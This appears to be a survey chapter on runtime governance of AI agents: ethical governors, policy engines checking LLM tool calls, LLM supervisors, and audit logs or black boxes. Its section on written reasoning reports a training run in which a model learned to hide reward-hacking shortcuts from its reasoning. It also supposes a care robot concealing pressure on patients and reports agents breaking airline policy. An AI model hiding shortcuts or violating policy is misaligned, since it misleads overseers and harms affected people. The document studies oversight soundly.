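Arkin designed the original ethical governor, on which the therapy robot's is based, for armed military robots. It sits between the robot's decision-making software and its weapons. Shim and Arkin explain that it can give approval only by setting a variable called "permission to fire" to true, and that its constraints come from international humanitarian law.

When the robot proposes to attack a target, the governor applies these tests in turn:

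1. *Prohibitions.* The attack must not break any ban in the laws of war, such as the ban on targeting civilians.
2. *Obligation.* At least one rule of engagement for the mission must require the attack. It isn't enough that nothing forbids it.
3. *Proportionality.* The governor estimates the harm to civilians and protected buildings. It looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep this harm acceptable, given the military importance of the target.

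If the attack fails a test, the robot holds its fire. Prohibitions therefore always override obligations, and doubtful cases default to inaction. This scheme is far simpler than a ranking of many duties, and it makes sense where the forbidden act is killing. The care robot couldn't use it, because withdrawing isn't always safe. Holding fire can also lead to deaths, such as those of soldiers the robot was supposed to protect, but the governor's rules don't class that as a breach.

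Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. In one scenario, an aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The rules of engagement call for an attack, but cemeteries are protected, so the governor blocks the attack. The aircraft's behaviours were hand-built, and the simulation supplied the facts about who and what was on the ground.

A second component, the *responsibility advisor*, shows the operator before a mission which obligations to use lethal force the robot will have, and requires them to accept responsibility by name. Arkin also designed an override that would let one operator stop an attack but require two people to authorise an attack the governor had refused. The team built a prototype of the pre-mission step, but the override interface remained a concept.

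### Target recognition and proportionality

Critics mostly accept that a program could apply the governor's tests to correct facts, but they doubt that a robot could get those facts. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that no sensor can reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, especially in wars where fighters don't wear uniforms. The laws of war don't give programmers a usable definition either, since they define a civilian mainly as someone who isn't a combatant. Telling the two apart often means working out what people intend, such as whether a man digging by a road is planting a bomb or clearing a ditch.

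Even a good recogniser could do badly where fighters are rare. Suppose it correctly labels 95 percent of fighters and 95 percent of civilians, and that 10 of the 1,000 people in a town are fighters. It will label about 10 fighters and 50 civilians as fighters, so about five in six of those will be civilians. The governor's first test will pass these civilians as legitimate targets because it relies on the same labels.

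Under the third test, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the advantage changes as a battle develops. Human Rights Watch raised this objection to Arkin's governor in *Losing Humanity* (2012) and argued that such decisions need human judgement about the particular situation. The governor can compare an estimate of civilian harm with a limit, but someone has to set the limit. If commanders set it before the mission, they are judging an attack whose circumstances they don't yet know.

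Arkin's main reply, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) and elsewhere, is that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also misidentify people and sometimes commit atrocities. In a 2006 survey by the US Army's medical command, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot doesn't act out of fear or revenge. It also doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait, move closer, or let someone shoot first when a target is uncertain. Arkin proposed using such robots only for narrow tasks, such as countering snipers, and alongside soldiers instead of in their place. He has also supported a moratorium until they can meet the standard.

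The comparison with soldiers is fair, but it makes the case for the governor depend on an error rate that nobody measured in these simulations. Waiting helps when the robot's uncertainty is detected, but not when the recogniser is confident and wrong, because nothing then triggers the governor to hold fire. Arkin's reply is weaker on proportionality, because even soldiers who judge an attack badly are judging the attack in front of them, whereas the governor applies a limit that someone chose earlier. A robot that fired only when the predicted civilian harm was zero would avoid this problem but would refuse many attacks that the law allows.

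## Rule engines over language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can write any text and pass it to any software it has access to, so a filter can't test all its possible actions. But the agent changes things outside the conversation mainly through *tool calls*, which are structured requests that name a tool and fill in its arguments. If a language model controlled the care robot, a report of a missed dose might look like this:

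callDoctor(patient = 12, drug = "warfarin", message = "...")

A separate program carries out each tool call, so a rule engine can act as a guard by checking the call first. The tool's name, the patient and the drug are easy to check, but the message is free text, and so is much of the robot's information about the situation. A patient might refuse by saying "not tonight, love", and something has to turn that into the fact "refused" before a rule can use it.

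Designers also have to decide which statements the engine should treat as facts. If it accepted everything the agent wrote, a mistaken agent could satisfy a rule about consent by writing that the patient had consented. The engine in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) therefore takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. *ActGov* (2026) lets a language model supply particular facts, such as where an argument came from, but leaves the decision to rules.

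### How AgenticRei decides

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present AgenticRei, a prototype engine for agents in businesses. It uses Rei, a policy language with permissions, prohibitions and obligations, and handles each tool call in three steps:

1. *Extract.* It reduces the call to a subject, an action and a resource, such as (records assistant, export, patient dataset). It also discards any credentials from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
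2. *Evaluate.* It looks up the relevant rules and returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default deny". It gives the last answer if no rule permits the action, or if something fails, such as a query that takes too long.
3. *Apply.* A permitted call runs. Otherwise the agent gets a message about the policy violation.

The language model plays no part in the verdict, and an audit record stores the rule that decided it.

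Default deny is the opposite of weak permission, so the care robot could not open the curtains or call the doctor until someone wrote a rule allowing that action.

Rules can refer to broad categories. A ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results if the engine's hierarchy of categories lists them as a kind of health information. The hierarchy serves the same function as constitutive norms, and a hospital can extend it without rewriting the ban.

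### A credential that outranks a ban

The main example of a conflict in AgenticRei concerns data exports. One rule forbids all agents from exporting a regulated dataset. Another permits it if the agent has a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. A third rule, called a *meta-policy* because it is about other rules, ranks the permission above the ban.

Suppose a records assistant tries to export a regulated dataset and presents the right credential. Both the ban and the permission apply, but the meta-policy gives the permission priority, so the export goes ahead. If the credential comes from another issuer, AgenticRei discards it during extraction, so only the ban applies and the engine blocks the export.

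This is the superiority relation of defeasible deontic logic under another name. Joshi and colleagues contrast it with policy engines already in use. In Cedar, a ban always overrides a permission, and Open Policy Agent resolves conflicts by the order in which it loads rule sets. Joshi and colleagues say such engines cannot express the export policy, which seems too strong, because an engineer could get the same verdicts by writing the exception into the ban ("no exports without this credential"). But whoever maintains the ban would then have to know about every exception, whereas a meta-policy lets a compliance office add one separately.

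In this small policy the ban isn't necessary, since default deny would stop an agent without the credential. It matters when another policy grants a wider permission, for example one that lets members of a research project export their own data. Someone then has to rank that permission against the ban. Every conflict in the published examples has a ranking, so the examples don't show what AgenticRei does without one.

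### Duties attached to permissions

A permission in AgenticRei can carry an obligation. For example, an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the chief information security officer. The engine adds this duty to the result of the call, records a deadline, and raises an alert if the agent misses it. Unlike a contrary-to-duty obligation, this duty arises from a permitted action. A hospital could use the same mechanism to make the care robot tell a patient whenever it calls the doctor against their wishes.

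A *dispensation* waives an obligation, just as a strong permission lifts a ban. In one example, a payments agent is banned from making high-value payments on its own. Approval from a named treasury authority lifts the ban, but the agent must then file a report with the US financial-crimes regulator within 15 days. If the payee belongs to an exempt category, a dispensation overrides the duty to file.

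The published rules don't quite match this description. They permit a payment only with the treasury's approval, whatever the amount, so default deny would block even a five-dollar payment without that approval, unless another policy permitted it. The reporting duty would also apply to every approved payment, however small. An engine enforces such mistakes exactly as written, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei still lacks tools for checking policies in advance.

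In preliminary measurements on one machine, AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds per decision, of which the query took less than one. But the prototype only simulates credential checks. It compares the issuer's name with the trusted name and doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged credential with the right name would pass. Joshi and colleagues were still connecting the engine to production agent software, and they didn't measure how much it reduces violations.

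They also distinguish issuing a duty from fulfilling it. The engine reliably issues the duty to notify the security officer, but the agent has to send the notification, and by then it has already installed the software.

### Engines with measured results

Yu and colleagues measured policy violations by testing NOMOS on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent has to follow a company's written policy, in this case an airline's. The agent was a fairly small open model that had the policy in its instructions throughout. Without NOMOS, 234 of the agent's 353 calls that changed something in the airline's system broke the policy. With NOMOS, 3 of 116 did.

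The number of calls presumably fell because NOMOS blocked some of them. The violation rate without the engine also depends on how strictly one reads the policy. It was 36.8 percent instead of 66.3 percent if a customer's approval can cover a batch of changes.

Two other systems report how often agents completed their tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) adds four hand-written checks to an airline agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) introduces FORGE, which checks calls against policies in Datalog, a logic programming language. Yu and colleagues summarise the results of both:

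| System | Test | Measure | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Airline | Calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| NOMOS | Retail | Calls that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| FORGE | Six selected airline and retail tasks | Successful trials | 58% | 98% |
| Four hand-written checks | Airline | Successful first attempts | 29.6% | 42.0% |

The rows aren't comparable because the agents and tasks differ, and FORGE's six tasks may well have suited it. Still, rules improved success, which is striking because in Pac-Man a filter that often blocked the best move ruined the agent's play. A customer-service agent that cancels the wrong booking may be unable to undo it, so blocking the call can save the task. NOMOS also reports which rule the agent broke, and the agent can use that to find another approach.

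Checking calls one at a time isn't always enough. An agent might have permission to read a private file and to use the network, but not to send the file's contents to a stranger. *ToolGuardian* (2026) can block the sending because the agent has already read the file. FORGE tracks how events depend on one another, so its rules can cover a summary of a patient's record as well as the record itself.

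### When the engine's rules disagree

Most of these engines resolve conflicts by applying the strictest rule. *ActGov* runs a call only if it falls within the permissions for the task and violates no security rule. *Agentao* (2026) checks certain absolute bans before its ordinary rules, and can also ask for confirmation instead of allowing or denying a call. FORGE offers tools that search a policy for contradictions before the policy is used.

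NOMOS has two kinds of rule. One blocks a tool while a condition holds ("no changes to a basic-economy booking"), and the other blocks it until a condition holds ("no changes until the customer confirms"). When a fact is missing, the first kind lets the call through and the second blocks it, so NOMOS uses the second kind for confirmations and authorisations where it can.

NOMOS does not rank these rules. If two of them require contradictory states before a tool can run, NOMOS detaches both from that tool. Suppose one rule allows refunds only while an order is pending, and another allows them only after delivery. Together they would block every refund, but after NOMOS detaches them, neither restricts refunds. Conflicting restrictions also leave the agent unrestricted in defeasible deontic logic when neither rule outranks the other.

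Rules can also block each other indirectly. A language model drafts the rules for NOMOS, and automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the airline drafts and 13 percent of the retail ones. One draft required customers to prove their identity before the agent used any tool, including the tools that establish identity. The checks catch this kind of deadlock within a single rule, but not when two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

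None of this would help much in the blood thinner case, because an engine that only blocks tool calls can enforce the ban on telling anyone, but it can't enforce the duty to tell the doctor.

### Springdrift's fourteen levels

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that runs continuously for weeks and has a fixed order of priority for every kind of norm. Each norm belongs to one of 14 levels, with ethical norms at the top, followed by legal ones. Each is also labelled "required", "ought" or "indifferent", and either possible or impossible to fulfil.

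When a user's request conflicts with one of the agent's own norms, the one with the higher level takes precedence. If the levels are equal, "required" overrides "ought". Eight further rules determine whether to accept, revise or reject the action based on the results.

With levels, designers don't have to rank every pair of rules, but how conflicts are resolved then depends heavily on the level they assign to each duty. Physical safety ranks above professional ethics, so if the care robot's designers treat respect for a refusal as a matter of professional ethics, even a mild risk of harm outranks it. If they make it a required ethical norm instead, no risk of harm outranks it.

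This calculus runs only after a language model has scored the planned action for problems. The calculus always gives the same answer for the same input, but the model may score the same action differently from one run to the next. Springdrift normally accepts an action that scores below 0.35 without consulting the calculus. The limits are stricter for emails, which it rejects at 0.50 or more. In one of Brady's examples, an email that reveals internal details scores 64 out of 125, or 0.51. If the model had rated one of the problems one point less serious on its five-point scale, the total would have been 60, or 0.48, and Springdrift could have returned the email for revision instead.

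Brady's worked examples also apply one of the eight rules in two different ways. The rule rejects an action if a norm at the legal level or above wins a conflict. In the first example, a user asks the agent to send a client an unreviewed report. A legal norm outranks the request, so the agent refuses. In the second, a user asks for research on EU regulation. The same legal norm outranks this request too, but the agent accepts it, on the grounds that the rule applies only when a user's norm overrides one of the agent's. Under that reading, the rule wouldn't have blocked the unreviewed report.

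Brady tested the calculus on all 7,056 pairs of possible norms. Every pair produced a result, and the result for a given pair was always the same. But the published counts suggest another fault. An impossible norm should have no force, whether it belongs to the user or the agent. Half of the norms are impossible, so this principle should settle three-quarters of the pairs. It settled exactly half, which is what would happen if the program checked only the user's norm. An impossible norm of the agent's could then still block a request. The tests missed this because they checked for consistency rather than correctness.

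Springdrift ran for 23 days with a single operator. It revised or rejected 37 percent of the 4,835 inputs, tool calls and replies it evaluated, partly because Brady was still adjusting the thresholds. Nobody measured how many of those decisions were right.

### Language models as supervisors

A rule engine can't tell whether a sentence is cruel or whether a joke hides a plan to self-harm. Some designers therefore use a language model as the supervisor. *Copewell* (Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng, 2026) describes a mental wellness app in which four specialised agents talk to users in different emotional states. A fifth, the Ethics Supervisor, monitors every conversation. It redirects agents that start giving medical advice and overrides all of them if it detects signs of a crisis.

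The supervisor then replies with a fixed structure that includes sympathy and the details of a local helpline. A language model detects the crisis but doesn't improvise the response, which seems a good division of labour.

In 50 internal tests, the system refused all 20 requests for medical advice and flagged all 30 crisis scenarios. Those 30 included exaggerated expressions of frustration, which the team had written to test for false alarms, so a perfect system would not have flagged all 30. Yenikent and colleagues report that the system over-reacted to these exaggerations, scoring 68 percent on them, but they also report 100 percent precision. It scored 72 percent on follow-up requests after a crisis, where it should have urged people more strongly to go to an emergency room.

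Copewell puts safety ahead of everything else but describes no ranking among other duties. It also avoids the hardest conflict in GRACE's therapy example, between a user's wish for privacy and a duty to report, because it refers users to a helpline and doesn't contact anyone itself.

Supervision by a language model is slower than a rule lookup. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each call that would change something, and found that it lengthened simulations by 74 percent on average. PolicyGuard's developers also found that its quality fell when they replaced the checking model, so a hospital would have to retest its supervisor after every such change.

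### Principles for the model itself

Developers can also write principles for the model to follow, with no separate supervisor. Microsoft published a draft of such principles, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, on 14 September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models.

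Microsoft's AI code of conduct ranks its own principles first, the policies of *operators* (organisations that build products on the models) second, and users' preferences third. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, highlights a clause that requires a model to fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. Models must never resist correction or shutdown, and text from files, websites and other AI systems has no authority over them by default.

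This order ranks the sources of norms, much as *lex superior* does. If the care robot ran on such a model, the hospital would be the operator and the patient the user. A hospital policy of reporting likely harm would outrank a patient's wish for silence, so the robot should call the doctor. But if the hospital's own policy contained both a duty to report and a duty to respect refusals, the order wouldn't resolve the conflict, and the model would have to use its judgement.

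Microsoft describes the code as a "north star", not a guarantee of how its models behave today. As of September, Microsoft wasn't using the draft in training, and a revised version is due to guide development from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own family of models, not the other models it hosts.

Written principles can apply to everything a model does, including what it says, and to situations that nobody anticipated. They can also call for positive acts, such as noticing that a patient is frightened and fetching someone. But nothing forces the model to comply. In the NOMOS tests, the agent was given the airline's policy and still broke it in most of the calls that changed something. Stronger models, or models trained on their principles, may do much better, but developers have to test whether they do.

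A rule engine can guarantee that a forbidden tool call doesn't run, however the model reasoned, if every call passes through the engine and a ban applies to the facts it has. The guarantee doesn't cover wrong facts, badly written rules, or conversation. For example, if a robot tells a patient that the blood thinner is optional, there is no tool call for the engine to block.

A hospital could reasonably use both, with an engine for the few actions that would be hard to undo and principles for the rest. The two can still conflict. If the model's principles require it to call the doctor but the engine has no rule permitting the call, the doctor isn't told about the refusal. If the engine permits the call and sets a deadline, but the model respects the refusal and doesn't call, the engine can't place the call itself. It can only alert staff once the deadline has passed, so for a blood thinner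 the hospital should set the deadline well before the missed dose becomes dangerous.

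## Recording the reasons for each action

When staff get an alert that the care robot has missed a deadline for calling the doctor, they need to know what facts the robot had and which rules it applied. They can find out if the supervisor stored each step of its reasoning. Neufeld and colleagues designed their supervisor to record events as well as filter actions.

### A log entry for the blood thinner

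The theorem prover in that supervisor marks every rule as applicable, discarded or defeated. Suppose the patient refuses the blood thinner, the hospital has ranked the duty to report above the duty of respect, and a call is the only way to notify the doctor. A full entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and norm base | 21:14, version 7 |
| Facts and their sources | refused (speech model), harmLikely (pharmacist's list) |
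| Available actions | remind, withdraw, call |
| r1: refused ⇒ O(¬notify) | Defeated by r2 |
| r2: harmLikely ⇒ O(notify) | Applied |
| r4: refused ⇒ O(¬remind) | Applied |
| r5: confused ⇝ O(remind) | Discarded |
| r6: O(notify) ⇒ O(call) | Applied |
| Ranking used | r2 > r1 |
| Verdict | Call |

A reviewer can see that the duty of respect applied but was overridden because another duty ranked higher. If the hospital's staff think the robot should have stayed silent, they can tell which line to change.

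The discarded rule is harder to interpret. The supervisor didn't have the fact "confused", which could mean either that the patient was lucid or that the robot never checked. Designers should also log which labels the robot tested.

"Defeated" is ambiguous too. Here r1 is defeated because a higher-ranked rule overrode it. But when the prover searches for the least bad action, it also marks the rules against each tested action as defeated, even though those duties are still in force and the robot is about to break some of them. If a log contained only the prover's labels, overridden and violated duties would look the same. Each entry should therefore record whether it comes from the ordinary check or from this search.

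### Violation reports

The Pac-Man supervisor stores a violation report whenever it finds no compliant move. The report contains the available moves and the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, which is enough to reconstruct the scene. Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to confirm that Pac-Man had no compliant alternative.

The test records also showed the case the rules had missed, in which a blue ghost turned edible after Pac-Man had committed to its move. Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games before Neufeld and colleagues added the danger-zone rules and none in 100 games afterwards, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

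The case still shows a limit of violation reports. A report that appears only when no move complies wouldn't cover this failure, because Pac-Man had a safe move available and the supervisor had approved a different one. The game's count of eaten ghosts showed that something had gone wrong. A hospital likewise needs a record of outcomes that doesn't depend on the supervisor, such as patients' complaints, to compare with the log.

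### What AgenticRei keeps and leaves out

AgenticRei, the rule engine for business agents, writes an audit record for every decision, including the ones that comply. The record contains the rule that matched the request, the time the decision took, the issuers of any credentials, and a *hash* of the loaded policy, which is a short code computed from the policy file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code. If a hospital changed its ranking in March, an investigator could use the hash to tell whether a call happened under the old ranking or the new one. Nobody can recover the rules from the hash alone, so the hospital also has to keep a copy of every version.

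Joshi and colleagues acknowledge several omissions. The record lists the names of attributes but not their values, so for the care robot it might show that the request included a drug, but not that the drug was warfarin. It also leaves out the full set of facts the engine assembled for the request, which an investigator would need to rerun the decision. The program only adds entries to the log, but someone with access to the file could alter an old entry without being detected. A common remedy is to put a hash of the previous entry into each new one, which makes later changes detectable.

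Duties that follow an action need further evidence. AgenticRei registers the duty to notify the security officer, but it can't yet verify that the officer received the message. Joshi and colleagues propose that the officer's system issue a signed receipt, which the engine would store with the duty. A query could then list every duty issued in a given month, with its deadline and receipt.

### What a proof trace can't explain

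A patient reading the robot's log may want to know which rule required it to call the doctor. An engineer may want to know why the learned policy proposed another reminder, and a court may want to know who should be held responsible for the result. A *proof trace*, the recorded chain from facts and rules to a verdict, shows which rule applied, but not why the policy made its proposal or who should be held responsible.

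In the earlier Pac-Man example, the trace shows why the supervisor removed north, but not why Pac-Man then went east instead of stopping, since both were permitted. Designers could also log the policy's estimates, and for Pac-Man's simple policy they could calculate how much each feature, such as the distance to a ghost, contributed to each estimate. A large neural network has no such short list of features, and its estimates don't reveal the trade-off behind them, as with the two care robots that behaved alike despite different rewards.

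This matters most when the rules leave a choice open. If nobody had ranked r1 and r2, the trace would show that the robot was allowed to call or withdraw, but not that it withdrew because calling would have lost it a point.

The trace doesn't establish who is responsible either. It includes the ranking "r2 > r1", but not who chose it or who decided which drugs make harm likely. A hospital could add those names, much as Arkin's responsibility advisor has operators accept responsibility by name. The hospital could also store an adviser's name with each correction.

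Names are less useful when an agent's powers grow gradually. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that relax an agent's confirmation requirements step by step, until a system approved as a cautious pilot has the powers of a high-risk one. Separate teams own the model, the infrastructure and the policy, and none of them can work out who authorised a disputed action. Joshi and colleagues want to make the limit on an agent's powers part of the policy, so that raising it requires a recorded policy change.

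Their published payment rules don't fully achieve this. The extraction step labels a payment as "high value" before the engine evaluates it, and the rules contain no threshold. Someone could apparently raise the threshold in the extraction step without changing the hash.

### Reasoning that a model writes about itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and designers could store this text next to the proof trace. The text may explain why the model proposed an action, which the trace can't. But it may also leave out what led to the model's choice, whereas the trace records the steps that produced the verdict.

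Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

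Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, from 100 to 126. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a slight improvement even though the behaviour had got worse.

A care robot's model could learn the same habit. If trainers penalized it for writing that it would pressure a patient who had refused, it might stop writing this but still pressure the patient.

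A theorem prover isn't trained, so it can't learn to write a more flattering trace. But training the agent can affect the facts the prover receives. If a robot has learned to pressure patients whose refusals the speech model misses, its traces will contain valid reasoning from incomplete facts.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts even at the end of Google's run. Reviewers can treat an admission as a lead, but they shouldn't assume the model behaved well because it didn't mention a shortcut. Trainers should avoid penalising what the model admits.

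### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a robot version of the aircraft flight recorder in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal state. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should include the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, so that investigators can find out why the robot made a wrong decision.

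*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect what the robot does. The standard requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, but the field for each decision and its reason is optional, so a manufacturer could leave every reason blank and still comply. In one example, a robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". A care robot could record "r2 > r1" in the same field.

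When the box is full, new records overwrite the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. That may be enough to investigate a crash, but a patient who misses a blood thinner could come to harm days later, after the record of the refusal has been overwritten.

Images take up most of the space. The draft standard's example includes a camera image of 307,200 bytes every 10 seconds, or about 2.7 gigabytes a day. A 1,000-byte log entry every 2 seconds would need 43 megabytes a day. A hospital that stored the two separately could keep the reasons for much longer than the images.

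Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tried out a black box in a staged accident. Volunteers played warehouse staff, one of them wearing a powered exoskeleton. The exoskeleton wearer scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Later, the wearer drops a box on his own face. Two other volunteers, who hadn't seen the events, investigated by interviewing the participants and reading the log.

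The investigators were confident that the box fell because the exoskeleton had lost power, since every reading went to zero at that moment. They were less sure about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that the worker hadn't pushed his colleague, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log. The exoskeleton had no normative supervisor, so the exercise tested the value of recorded facts, not of recorded reasons. Nobody repeated the investigation without the log to see how much the log had helped.

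### The legal duty to keep records

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It doesn't require a proof trace, so a system could comply without recording the reasons for its actions.

This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new law postponed most of the duties in the chapter containing Article 12. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The National Law Review lists medical devices and machinery among these products, so the later date would probably apply to a high-risk care robot.

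### Who may read the log

A detailed log can reveal information that the robot has a duty to keep confidential. The care robot must not tell anyone that a patient refused a vitamin pill, but anyone who opens its log can read the word "refused". The draft black-box standard also has optional fields for audio clips and camera images, which could capture visitors and other patients.

AgenticRei protects privacy by leaving attribute values out of its log, but this makes its decisions harder to check. A hospital could instead encrypt the values and decrypt them only for a complaint or an investigation. The log would then be less useful for routine reviews, which might catch a problem before anyone complains.

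Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend giving different readers different views of the same record. An auditor needs the version of the policy and the permissions in force. Someone affected by an action may need to know only what the agent did, what authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. A program could fill in a fixed template from the proof trace to produce a message such as "The robot called your doctor at 21:14 because missing this medicine could harm you. Hospital rules put this above your refusal. To object, contact the ward manager."

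Published designs rarely explain how to challenge an agent's action. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, ways to repair a wrong action in 2, and a way to challenge an action in 1. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. Developers may also have controls they don't describe in public.

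The audit included no data from users or other affected people, so it can't show whether patients would understand a reason log or could use one to contest a decision successfully. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a log can serve as evidence in an accountability procedure but can't replace the procedure. A patient may understand that r2 outranks r1 and still have nobody to appeal to. Even a successful appeal could only change the ranking for future cases, because the doctor would already know about the refusal.
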